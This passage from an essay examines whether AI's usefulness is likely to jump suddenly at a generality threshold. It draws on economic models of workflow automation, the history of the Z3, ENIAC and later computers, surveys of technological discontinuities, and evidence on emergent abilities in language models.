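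At each threshold, the benefit of further improvement jumps, though the time itself still does not. Just below the second threshold, raising α by one percentage point saves about 0.05 units of time, and just above it, the same improvement saves more than 1. A firm would see years of small gains and then a short period of large ones.

Data on how people use AI fit the model. Demirer and colleagues find that AI does neighboring steps more often than expected by chance, and that it is more likely to do a given step in workflows where it also does the steps on either side. AI does fewer of the steps suited to it when those steps are more scattered. The researchers used a language model to order many of the tasks, but the results also hold for business processes ordered by practitioners. These findings are evidence about which steps people give to AI, but they don't test whether costs fall quickly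 beyond a threshold.

Having AI do several tasks in a chain saves time on checking. Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* gives another reason why automating only some tasks may not save time, which is that people get better at a task by doing related ones. In a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), Trammell imagines a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. An AI takes over the writing. If the programmer is half as productive at debugging code that someone else wrote, debugging now takes the whole day and the AI has saved no time. If AI then learns to debug as well, it saves the whole day at once.

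Trammell's model comes closer than the others to producing a jump in usefulness. When AI becomes able to do the first tasks in a closely linked group, it may add nothing, because workers keep doing those tasks by hand to stay good at the rest. Once AI can do the remaining tasks too, the firm can use all the automation it had left unused. But groups can reach this point at different times, so a jump across the economy requires AI to complete many of them at about the same time. Machines that learn from experience could bring further gains by learning across more tasks than any one person does.

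### The drop-in remote worker

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that AI would develop from a chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker" for office work, which would join a company like a new remote employee and use the same software and messages. He expected earlier AI to spread slowly, since companies would have to change their workflows and build new tools around it. A drop-in worker wouldn't require these changes. If it arrived before companies had finished adapting to the earlier systems, the value they got from AI could rise rather suddenly.

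The argument works for companies that chose to wait. Suppose an AI tool would save a firm 40 a year, but adopting it requires a reorganization that costs 100, and the tool will be out of date in two years. The firm would lose money by adopting it, so it waits. A later AI saves 60 a year and needs no reorganization. The firm's annual saving jumps from 0 to 60, though the later AI saves only 50% more than the first tool would have. A firm that had paid to adopt the first tool would gain only another 20 a year.

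Part of the forecast has come true. AI agents can now use ordinary software and complete some tasks that take a person about a week. But OpenAI's agents still do much better at some of the company's research work than at the rest. A manager would still have to work out which parts of a job such an agent can do, and check its results. The patterns Demirer and colleagues found also suggest that the arrangement of work still matters, though some of their data on AI use dates from 2025. The arrangement should matter much less for an AI that can replace a person.

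Today's models also learn poorly on the job, which would be a serious weakness in a new employee. Nobody has built a drop-in worker, an AI that can fill most remote jobs, so it is still unknown whether one would spread suddenly. Even if it did, the need for physical work and the supply of chips would limit its effect on the economy, at least at first.

### Competing with people

AI Impacts considers a more general version of this idea, the human-competition threshold. People already do most of the world's work, so an AI slightly worse than they are might be worth little, while one slightly better might be worth a great deal. This jump in value wouldn't require a natural level of intelligence at which abilities suddenly improve. It could make AI an exception among technologies, since few inventions compete with anything as common and important as people.

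AI Impacts replies that people vary widely in skill, so AI overtakes them one at a time. Even overtaking one person needn't involve a threshold, because the AI will be better at some of that person's tasks and worse at others. The exception is when an employer has to choose one or the other for the whole job.

How gradual the rise is depends on the range of human skill and how quickly AI crosses it. Suppose the most skilled people in an occupation can handle tasks ten times as long as the least skilled can. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, as METR found in early 2025, AI crosses that range in 23 months. At the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it takes 12 months. The reply AI Impacts published in 2018 is less reassuring now. The rise would still be gradual, but an employer who reviews staffing once a year might experience it as a single step.

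In the uneven-skills argument, a self-driving car is already far better than people at noticing bicycles by the time it is good enough to replace a driver. The first AI to match people overall might likewise bring sudden improvements in every ability where it was already ahead.

AI Impacts answers that large jumps are rare, even though new technologies often replace old ones. People can also use a machine's strengths before it is ready to replace them. Self-driving cars won't cause a jump in navigation, for instance, because drivers already let computers plan their routes. Results on classification, or sorting items into categories, support this reply. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates that a small AI system can replace 80% of the human labor in a simple two-category problem, and a medium-sized one 91%. If automating the rest would cost too much, a firm can leave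 it to people.

Some of an AI's strengths are harder to combine with a person's. AI Impacts concedes that if a computer is very fast but can't drive safely, a human driver can't use its speed. The same is true when an AI can write a week's worth of code in an hour but someone has to understand all of it before the company can use it. Most of the AI's speed is wasted until it can also be trusted with that step.

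## What happened when computers became general-purpose

Computers are the clearest case of a technology crossing a universality threshold, and historians have a good record of what followed. If universality brings a sudden jump in usefulness, the jump should be visible in the 1940s.

### Deutsch's jumps to universality

David Deutsch argues in *The Jump to Universality*, a chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity*, that computers repeated a much older pattern. He says people have often changed a system slightly to solve a narrow problem and ended up with one that could do everything a system of its kind can do.

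Early scripts had a picture for each word, so a scribe had to invent a picture for each new word and teach it to every reader. Then some scribes began to use each picture for the opening sound of its word. In English, pictures of a tent, a rock, an eagle, a zebra and a nose would spell "treason". With this small change in the rules, people could write every word in their language, including words that nobody had coined yet. Numerals have a similar history. The highest Roman symbol stood for a thousand, so a large number began with a string of these symbols that readers had to count. In the Indian system, a digit's value depends on its position, and ten digits are enough to write any whole number.

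Deutsch himself points out that usefulness mostly didn't jump in these cases. Scribes who had an alphabet usually kept their pictograms and used the alphabet for rare words and foreign names. The Babylonians had an effectively universal numeral system by 1900 BCE, but it had 59 digits and no zero, and everyday arithmetic was harder in it than in Roman numerals. Arab scholars adopted Indian numerals in about the ninth century, but by Deutsch's account the Arab world didn't generally use them for another thousand years. Movable type made little difference in eleventh-century China, where printers needed thousands of characters, but a huge difference in fifteenth-century Europe, where they needed a few dozen letters.

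Deutsch suggests that the largest benefits of universality come from uses nobody has thought of yet, so a society that rarely changes has no reason to value it. A simpler explanation is that the first universal systems were often clumsy, which fits the Babylonian numerals and Chinese type better.

In the 1820s, Charles Babbage designed the Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator for printing tables of functions such as logarithms. He then realized that a machine could read its instructions from punched cards, punch new cards for later use and choose its next card according to its results so far. This design, the Analytical Engine, would have been a universal computer, and Ada Lovelace saw that it could do algebra or compose music. Babbage knew what he had designed and lived in a society that was changing quickly, but he never built either machine, and almost everyone ignored the idea for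 a century.

Someone later built a programmable machine out of electrical relays, and its history makes it hard to believe Deutsch's view that the computer revolution would have come a hundred years earlier if Babbage had used relays instead of cogs.

### The Z3, a universal computer in principle

Konrad Zuse built the Z3 in Berlin between 1938 and 1941. It read arithmetic operations from a punched tape and carried them out in order. It had no instruction for choosing what to do next on the basis of a result, and it couldn't calculate which memory location to use. Both abilities seem essential to a general-purpose computer. Yet Raúl Rojas (1997), in *How to Make Zuse's Z3 a Universal Computer*, proved that the Z3 could in principle do any computation that another computer with a limited memory can do. His method replaces decisions with arithmetic:

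1. Glue the ends of the tape together, so that the machine repeats the same program.
2. To choose one of several sections of the program, run them all but let only the chosen one change the memory. Give each section a number *t*, which is 0 for the chosen section and 1 for the rest. Wherever a section would replace an old value *a* with a new value *b*, have it store *ta* + (1 − *t*)*b* instead. This equals *b* in the chosen section and *a* in all the others.
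3. To find *t* for section *i* when the program wants section *z*, calculate *d* = (*z* − *i*)² and divide it by *d* − *e*, where *e* is a very small number. The answer is 0 if *i* is the section wanted, and slightly more than 1 if it isn't. Adding 2¹⁶ and subtracting it again removes the excess, because the machine drops digits that are too small to store.
4. To read a memory location whose number the program has just calculated, read every location it might be and use the same trick to keep only the right one.
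5. To stop, divide zero by zero, which makes the Z3 halt.

A single loop of this kind can imitate any Turing machine whose tape fits into the memory, but it is extremely slow. Step 4 takes about 40 tape instructions for every location the program might access. The Z3 could store 64 numbers. If the program might access 50 of those locations, one lookup takes 2,000 instructions, compared with one on a modern computer. The Z3 took nearly a second to add and about three seconds to multiply or divide, so the lookup would take around 14 minutes, and each step of the imitated Turing machine needs several lookups.

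Rojas, who proved that the Z3 was universal, says that nobody would program it the way his proof requires. Allied bombs destroyed the machine during the Second World War, more than fifty years before he published the proof. Nobody knew the Z3 was universal while it existed, and its universality did not make it more useful.

### Rewiring ENIAC

ENIAC was useful before it became easy to program. The University of Pennsylvania built it for the US Army between 1943 and 1945, with almost 18,000 vacuum tubes. It could do 5,000 additions a second, about 4,000 times as many as the Z3. But it had no program in the modern sense, so for every problem its staff ran cables between its units and set switches all over the machine, in effect building a new special-purpose computer out of the same parts. According to the Computer History Museum, planning and setting up each configuration took many days. The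 staff then ran the problem for as long as they had data, and typically changed to another only once every few weeks, according to an account on Columbia University's computing history site.

The parts also limited what a program could do. The multiplier had 24 controls, each defining one multiplication, so a program could contain at most 24 multiplications, although it could repeat each one. Every test of a condition used up one of ten counting devices.

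In 1947 von Neumann realized that ENIAC could be wired permanently to carry out a fixed list of basic instructions. Haigh, Priestley and Rope (2014), in *Engineering “The Miracle of the ENIAC”*, traced the conversion through letters and the operators' log book. Adele Goldstine wrote the first detailed plan, a group under Jean Bartik developed it, and Nick Metropolis and Klara von Neumann carried out the final version in the spring of 1948. Each instruction had a two-digit code. Programmers entered the codes on banks of ten-position switches that ENIAC's designers had meant for tables of numbers, and the machine read them in order, jumping to another place in the program when an instruction required it. After that, programmers could set up a new problem by changing the switches, without rewiring the machine.

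| | ENIAC in 1945 | ENIAC in 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| How people programmed it | Cables and switches across the whole machine | Coded instructions on banks of switches |
| Time for one addition | 200 microseconds | 1,200 microseconds |
| Several additions at once | Yes | No |
| Memory it could write to | 200 digits | 200 digits |
| Longest program | Depended on the controls each unit had | About 1,460 instructions |

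So the conversion made addition six times slower, and it slowed problems that had used several units at once even more. The loss was greater at first because the converted machine kept failing until Metropolis turned its clock down from 100 to 60 kilohertz, at which speed an addition took 2,000 microseconds.

Many problems didn't slow down nearly as much, because ENIAC spent a lot of its time reading and punching cards, which took 0.6 seconds per card both before and after the conversion. Suppose each step of a problem reads one card, does 500 additions and punches one card. The cards take 1.2 seconds. The additions took 0.1 seconds before the conversion and 0.6 after, so the total rose from 1.3 seconds to 1.8, an increase of 38%.

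Haigh and colleagues give no figure for the set-up time saved. If set-up fell from five days to half a day, the conversion saved time overall, despite the loss of speed, on any problem of this kind that had previously run for less than about 12 days. For a problem that consisted entirely of additions, it saved time only if the original run was shorter than a day. The conversion is a real example of Christiano's trade-off between speed and generality.

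### Whether ENIAC became more useful

According to lists cited by Haigh and colleagues, ENIAC worked on 12 problems before the conversion, an average of one every ten weeks, and about 75 more by August 1952, an average of one every three weeks. Part of the improvement had nothing to do with programming, since the earlier period includes the months when the Army took ENIAC apart, moved it to Maryland and struggled to get it working again.

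The problems also became more ambitious. The first one after the conversion was a simulation for the Los Alamos laboratory that followed individual neutrons through an exploding atomic bomb, using random numbers to decide what each one hit. Von Neumann had expected an early version to use 80 to 90% of the original ENIAC's programming capacity. According to Haigh and colleagues in *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*, the new programming method removed most of the old limits and allowed a considerably more complex simulation, though the laboratory had to wait for the conversion before running it. The program's second version had about 840 instructions.

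ENIAC's new style of programming therefore made it more useful, letting it handle perhaps two or three times as many problems, and more complex ones. This was valuable to the few groups that had access to it, but it was hardly a transformation. The change mostly made the machine more convenient, because the original ENIAC could already repeat steps and choose between them.

The Manchester Baby, the first computer to keep its program and data in the same electronic memory, was much less useful. In June 1948, it took 52 minutes to run a 17-line program that found the highest factor of 2¹⁸, an answer that was already known (Shustek, 2016, *Programming the ENIAC*). It had room for only 32 words of program and data. Its designers built it to test a new kind of memory that used cathode-ray tubes, and they soon reused its parts in a larger computer.

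The Baby differs from a computer that anyone would want mainly in speed and memory, though Deutsch said in *The Deutsch Files II* (Naval, 2024) that those are the only ways aliens could improve on our computers.

### The falling cost of computing

The economist William Nordhaus compiled the longest record of what computing costs. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he compared clerks doing sums by hand with mechanical calculators and electronic computers. He found that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual calculation, depending on the standard of comparison, and that nearly all of this came after a major break in the trend around the Second World War. Even the lower figure works out at about 60% a year over the six decades after the break.

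Engineers replaced gears and relays with vacuum tubes in the 1940s, which explains most of the difference in speed between the Z3 and ENIAC. ENIAC was already this fast when people programmed it with cables, and its later conversion to stored-program operation would appear as a fall on a graph of additions per second. A jump in speed in that decade is therefore weak evidence for a universality threshold.

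Universality probably did more for the growth that followed. *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*, by Haigh, Priestley and Rope, describes how computer designers in the late 1940s were reacting to ENIAC's complexity. ENIAC had a separate adding circuit in each of its 20 accumulators, and its small working memory used 11,000 tubes. The new designs had one central adder and stored programs and data together in a much cheaper kind of memory. EDSAC, a computer at Cambridge that came into regular use in early 1950, needed only about 3,000 tubes in total. Such machines could also serve many different buyers, whose money paid for the development of better computers.

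Growth of 60% a year multiplies performance by about 110 in ten years and by about 12,000 in twenty. If universality is partly responsible for this growth, it had an enormous effect on the world, but it did so by making computers improve faster, and the benefits took decades to arrive. Someone comparing computers from 1947 and 1949 would have seen little of this effect.

### Machines that were not universal

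Universal computers took a long time to displace other machines. Los Alamos, one of the keenest users of computers anywhere, owned nothing more advanced than punched-card equipment until 1952, and borrowed time on other people's computers. Engineers used slide rules until pocket calculators became affordable in the 1970s. Analogue computers, which represent a quantity by something continuous such as a voltage, remained common in flight simulation and control-system design through the 1960s because they could solve certain equations quickly and cheaply.

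In *The Jump to Universality*, Deutsch explains why no analogue computer can be universal. In his example, a goatherd keeps count by reeling out string to the length of each goat that leaves the pen, then reeling it back in as the goats return. Every measurement is slightly wrong, and after enough goats the errors add up to the length of a whole goat. If the goatherd measures to within a tenth of an inch and rounds each length to the nearest inch, the small errors disappear at every step and the string can record a flock of any size. Digital machines constantly round in this way, which is a simpler form of error correction than von Neumann's majority votes. Analogue machines can't do this because any value might be the right one.

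Analogue computers were still useful because most of their jobs were short enough for the errors not to matter. Digital computers replaced them after becoming cheap enough to do the same jobs. In about 1970, several companies put an entire universal computer on one silicon chip, so the designer of a washing machine could buy a standard chip and program it instead of inventing a special circuit. Deutsch counts this as another jump to universality, although the computers of 1950 could eventually have computed anything a microprocessor could. The change was in price, since two decades of rapid improvement had made it reasonable to use a universal computer for a trivial task.

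This resembles the worked example with 1,000 tasks, where people adopt a general system for one use after another as its running cost falls.

### The delay before productivity rose

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year from the late 1940s to 1973. From 1973 to 1995, while businesses were buying computers in large numbers, it grew by only about 1.5% a year. In the mid-1990s, nearly fifty years after the first universal electronic computers, growth rose to around 3% and stayed there for roughly a decade. Economists generally give computers and communications equipment much of the credit.

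The economic historian Paul David thought the delay was normal. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he compared computers with electric power. Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't reach half until the 1920s. Many early adopters put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The big savings came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up cheaper, single-story buildings. These changes required new factories, and it made little sense to abandon old ones that were still profitable.

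Computers required the same kind of reorganization as electric motors, but they also needed programs. A firm with a universal computer had to pay programmers to describe every procedure the machine was to carry out, and this remained slow and expensive long after hardware had become cheap.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI development at Tesla, used this record to argue that AI would not bring a sudden jump. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had looked for the effects of computers and mobile phones in economic growth figures and couldn't find them. Growth had stayed at about 2% a year. Even inventions remembered as sudden arrived in stages; the first iPhone, for example, had no app store. He said each technology spread so gradually that its effects blended into the same smooth growth curve, and he expected the same of AI.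 He regards AI as a continuation of computing and of centuries of automation.

Patel objected that computers make workers more productive, whereas AGI would itself be a worker, and developers could make as many copies as they had chips for. He added that economic growth, now about 2% a year, was perhaps a tenth of that before the industrial revolution, so at least one technological change has raised the rate. Karpathy remained suspicious of predictions that depend on another such increase.

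The smooth curve is weaker evidence than it looks because it doesn't show what growth would have been without computers. If older sources of growth were running out, keeping the rate at 2% may have required something as important as the computer. Jones and Tonetti estimate that most productivity growth since 1950 would have been missing if businesses had automated nothing new, which suggests that a great deal can change while the growth rate stays steady.

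Patel's objection is a good one if it is about programming. The long delay after computers became universal in the 1940s had a lot to do with the human work that each new use required. An AI that could learn a job by itself would remove much of that work, so the history of computers may be a poor guide to how fast it would spread. But the delay does support Karpathy against anyone who expects universality alone to bring a sudden jump in usefulness.

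### How often technologies jump

Computers are only one case. In 2020 AI Impacts published *Discontinuous progress in history*, a survey of nearly forty technological trends. The researchers searched each trend's record of best results for discontinuities. They called one large if it was worth more than a hundred years of earlier progress, and robust if the previous trend was clear enough for the result to be reliable. Ten advances met both conditions:

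| Advance | Measure on which it jumped |
|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Height of structures |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships |
| First and second transatlantic telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866 | Speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic |
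| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given mass |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1958 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconductivity |

AI Impacts also found several dozen smaller or less certain discontinuities. About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. AI Impacts treats this share as an upper limit for technology in general, because it had looked for trends likely to contain jumps.

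The list shows that large jumps happen, but some of them were not very useful at first. The *Great Eastern* lost money as a passenger ship, and its greatest success was laying the 1866 telegraph cable. The 1858 cable stopped working after about three weeks. The superconductor discovered in 1987 works at much higher temperatures than earlier ones, but most hospital scanners still use an older type. Nuclear weapons and the 1866 cable mattered at once, but each did one specific thing extremely well, and none of the ten advances made anything more general.

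Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them much rarer in fields that move fast. If a technology improves by 1% a year, a hundred-year jump makes it 2.7 times better. In computing, at 60% a year, a hundred-year jump would make computers about 260 quintillion times better, and even a ten-year jump would make them 110 times better. A computer that was suddenly ten times better than its predecessors would count as less than five years of progress, even though buyers would notice the difference. The absence of computers from the list is therefore weak evidence about whether AI, another fast-moving field, could improve enough in one step to surprise people.

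### The return of specialized chips

For decades, general-purpose chips outcompeted specialized ones. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth (2021) argue that this success depended on a cycle. The chips had so many uses that they sold in huge numbers, the revenue paid for better chips, and those attracted more users. A specialized chip could be faster at its own task, but it cost tens of millions of dollars to develop, and a customer could often get the same speed by waiting for the next general-purpose chips.

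How long that wait takes depends on how fast the general-purpose chips improve. According to Thompson and Spanuth, their performance per dollar was rising by 48% a year in the early 2000s but only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013, as it became harder to shrink transistors profitably. The table shows how long a specialized chip would keep its lead at each rate:

| Initial advantage of the specialized chip | General chips improve by 48% a year | General chips improve by 8% a year |
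|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.8 years | 9 years |
| 10 times as fast | 6 years | 30 years |
| 100 times as fast | 12 years | 60 years |

Thompson and Spanuth estimate that a specialized chip with a hundredfold advantage had to sell about 83,000 copies to be worth developing when universal chips were improving at the faster rate, but only about 15,000 at the slower rate. They expect the cycle to reverse. Each group of users that leaves for specialized chips reduces the money for improving universal ones, which gives the next group a stronger reason to leave. People whose tasks are too rare or too varied to justify their own chip are left with processors that improve slowly.

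Machine learning is their leading example of a use that has moved away from universal processors. It repeats a few operations, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, so often that small savings on each one add up to a lot. Developers first turned to graphics chips and then to processors designed specifically for neural networks, such as Google's. The most general AI systems thus run mainly on hardware that trades some generality for speed, whereas ENIAC's programmers gave up speed for generality in 1948. A universal processor still loads the data and handles miscellaneous tasks for these chips, much as ENIAC's operators did.

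## Whether machine learning has made sudden jumps

In theory, neural networks became universal in Turing's sense in the early 1990s, about thirty years before they became general in the everyday sense. Machine learning therefore gives us a second case for comparing how useful each kind of universality is when it arrives.

### Proofs that neural networks can compute anything

A recurrent network feeds its own output back into itself, so it can keep calculating for as long as a problem needs. In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that such a network can simulate any Turing machine, and that 886 simple units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine.

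Their method stores the machine's tape in the base-4 digits of a few numbers, using 3 for a marked field and 1 for a blank one. The tape "mark, blank" becomes 3/4 + 1/16, or 0.8125. To put a blank in front, the network divides by 4 and adds 1/4, which gives 0.453125. To read the first field, it multiplies by 4 and subtracts 2, then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. A blank then gives 0 and a mark gives 1.

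This works for any tape only if the numbers have unlimited precision. A standard 64-bit number keeps 53 binary digits, enough for 26 fields. Like the Z3, recurrent networks gained nothing from being universal in the years after the proof. They came into wide commercial use about two decades later, for speech recognition and translation, once people had better training methods, more data and faster chips.

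Today's language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers to produce each new token (a word or part of a word). If a transformer has to answer immediately, it does the same number of sequential steps for a hard question as for an easy one. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) places the problems such transformers can solve within TC⁰, a class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth. Most theorists believe that many problems an ordinary computer handles easily lie outside this class. Letting the transformer write out intermediate steps before answering, a technique known as chain of thought, removes the limit. With no cap on the number of steps, it can imitate any Turing machine.

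*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes one way for a transformer to simulate a Turing machine. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the new state, the symbols written and the movement of the tape. This is slow, since a model that writes 100 tokens a second would take nearly four months to simulate a billion steps.

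These theorems also depend on what theorists allow to grow with the length of the computation. In the construction with one token per step, a longer computation needs a network with more layers. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved that a single transformer with fixed, finite precision can't reproduce certain Turing machines, such as one for arithmetic, on inputs of every length, but an agent that combines decision, execution and memory modules can. In practice the difference hardly matters, because the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion doubles it. Also, any agent that can write and run a Python program is as universal as the computer it uses.

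*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the universality of transformers encouraging because the proof shows that language models' trouble keeping track of changing information is not an inevitable result of their architecture. That is a fair reading, but the people who prove these theorems choose the network's weights by hand, and training may never find them. OpenAI built GPT-2 in 2019 from much the same components as the transformers in the proofs, but it was clearly not a general problem solver.

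### AlphaZero

In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same self-play method as AlphaGo Zero to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. According to DeepMind, AlphaZero needed 4 hours of training to overtake Stockfish, the leading chess program, 2 hours to overtake the leading shogi program, and 30 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Training was this fast partly because 5,000 of Google's machine-learning chips were generating the games.

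AI Impacts mentions a claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in the ability to play several games with the same system. It hasn't investigated the claim, and asks whether anyone had put much effort into that ability before. Some researchers had, and since 2005 they have run competitions in which programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game shortly before playing it. But those programs had only minutes to prepare on ordinary computers, so their results and AlphaZero's don't form a single trend.

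AlphaZero was a small advance when measured by chess ratings, which have a long history. It won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest, for a score of 57%. That is equivalent to a lead of about 50 rating points, about as much as the best chess programs were gaining every year or two.

AlphaZero was also less general than it sounds. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network couldn't play Go. The learning method was general, but only across games with fixed rules and no hidden information. DeepMind later extended the method to Atari video games and to the search for faster ways of multiplying tables of numbers, but AlphaZero itself had little effect outside board games. Even in chess, the strongest program for most of the time since 2020 has been Stockfish, a specialized program whose developers added a small neural network that year.

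### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

GPT-3 was general in a much stronger sense, because a single trained network could attempt almost any task that someone could put into words. GPT-2 could already answer questions or summarize articles without any training for those tasks, though usually badly. It correctly answered 4.1% of the questions on Natural Questions, a test made from real search queries.

In May 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. They tested it mainly by "few-shot" prompting, which puts a few examples of a task, typically between 10 and 100, in the model's prompt without training it further. Specialized systems at the time had usually trained on thousands of examples of each task. The table shows some of GPT-3's reported scores.

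| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Best other system at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 86% | 68% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 71% | 68% |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 85 | 91 |
| Mixed language tasks (SuperGLUE) | 72 | 89 |
| Search queries (Natural Questions) | 30% | 45% |
| High-school reading exams (RACE) | 47% | 90% |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 37 | 89 |
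| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | 49% | 76% |

GPT-3 did best at predicting words and recalling facts, which were close to what it had trained on. It was far behind the best models on tasks that required careful reading of a passage, and it did no better than chance on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On the SuperGLUE benchmark, it narrowly beat a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a 2018 model with about one five-hundredth as many parameters.

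GPT-3, the first broadly general system, was expensive and mostly worse than specialized systems, so crossing into generality brought no immediate leap in usefulness, as Christiano's trade-off argument predicts. GPT-3 also had precursors. Three months earlier, Microsoft had announced a language model with 17 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. When Brown and colleagues tested eight sizes of GPT-3, the average score rose smoothly with size.

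OpenAI's revenue grew sharply only after it launched ChatGPT. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes GPT-3 as a niche product that earned the company at most tens of millions of dollars a year. OpenAI reportedly had $28 million in revenue in 2022, including the month after ChatGPT's launch. During 2023, its revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion.

The largest proportional rise in the usefulness of language models began with ChatGPT, which changed how people could use them. Its underlying model was not a comparable advance in generality. OpenAI had finished training that model early in 2022 and was already selling closely related models to programmers. It then trained the model further to hold a conversation and put it on a free web page that anyone could use. GPT-4 was a real gain in ability, but it followed in March 2023, after the rise had begun.

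### Emergent abilities

Average scores can rise smoothly while individual abilities jump. Jason Wei and colleagues popularized this idea in a 2022 paper, which called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, a definition that *Emergence* (2025) quotes. On a typical graph, models score at chance level up to a certain size and well above it beyond that size.

One of their examples was adding two-digit numbers, which GPT-3 did almost perfectly. The next largest version, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of the sums right, and much smaller versions got hardly any. Another example was WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's failure had made some researchers suspect that models of its kind couldn't do the task at any size, but Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, performed well above chance. Chain-of-thought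 prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step, also helped only large models.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that other researchers use "emergent" for any ability that developers didn't train for, whether or not it appeared suddenly. Only sudden appearance is relevant to the universality threshold.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that most of the suddenness came from the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared on just two measures, neither of which gives credit for a nearly right answer. As with long tasks, the chances of getting each part right multiply. Suppose an answer has five digits, and four increasingly large models get each digit right 50%, 70%, 90% and 98% of the time. They get the whole answer right 3%, 17%, 59% and 90% of the time.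 When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the improvement became smooth. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a strict enough measure.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simpler version, in which a model of size *s* has an underlying score of *a* log *s* + *b* and the test shows only whether that score exceeds a pass mark τ. The score rises steadily with size, but the test result jumps from 0 to 1 at a single size. The paper recommends checking any claim of emergence by using a continuous score, varying the prompts, removing the worked examples and looking for changes inside the model that come before the visible jump.

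Schaeffer's argument gives more reason to think that jumps can be forecast than that usefulness grows smoothly. Someone who tracks accuracy per digit can see a success coming. But a person who wants to add two numbers has no use for a sum with four correct digits out of five, so the all-or-nothing score is the right one for that person, and the jump is real. Finding a smooth measure after a jump is also much easier than knowing beforehand which one to watch.

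### Changes that survive better measures

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which some sharp jumps remained even on continuous measures. In one line of work, a model stays at chance on a hard task until its training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls below a certain value, which is the same for models of different sizes. If that holds generally, developers who have found the threshold for an ability can predict when later models will acquire it, because training loss falls predictably. They still can't predict an ability whose threshold no model has reached. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looks for points where the vocabulary a model produces reorganizes abruptly even though its loss falls smoothly.

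The clearest sudden change inside language models involves induction heads. An induction head is a small mechanism that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. If a story has mentioned "Mrs. Abernathy" once, the mechanism helps the model predict "Abernathy" the next time it reaches "Mrs." This requires two parts in successive layers, one that marks each token with the token before it and one that searches those marks, so a transformer with a single layer can't form an induction head.

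In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, which shows how much it learns from what it has just read. According to the 2025 review, they studied 34 models, and every one with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before the change, models gave the correct 500th token less than about 16% more probability than the correct 50th (0.15 nats). Afterward, they gave it about 49% more (0.4 nats). Induction heads formed during the same short period.

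This measure is continuous, so the change isn't an artifact of scoring. But it didn't cause a jump in usefulness from one product to the next. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so on the same timetable it would have gone through the change in the first 2% of its training. The change also happens in models too small to be commercially useful. Users may therefore never see a sudden change in how a network works, because developers release models long after it happens.

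A sharper break in overall capability came in 2024 with reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several growth curves on four measures, using data up to early 2026. Progress had sped up on three of the four. Two straight lines fit those three best, with a one-off jump from ordinary models to reasoning models and progress two to three times faster afterward.

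Two of Epoch AI's measures combine many benchmarks in a way that avoids much of Schaeffer's objection. The mathematics index, for example, scores each model's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a typical question has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 12% if the model's ability is 2 units lower and 88% if it is 2 units higher. Success on any one question can therefore rise steeply while ability rises steadily, so a jump in ability is stronger evidence of sudden progress than a jump on one test.

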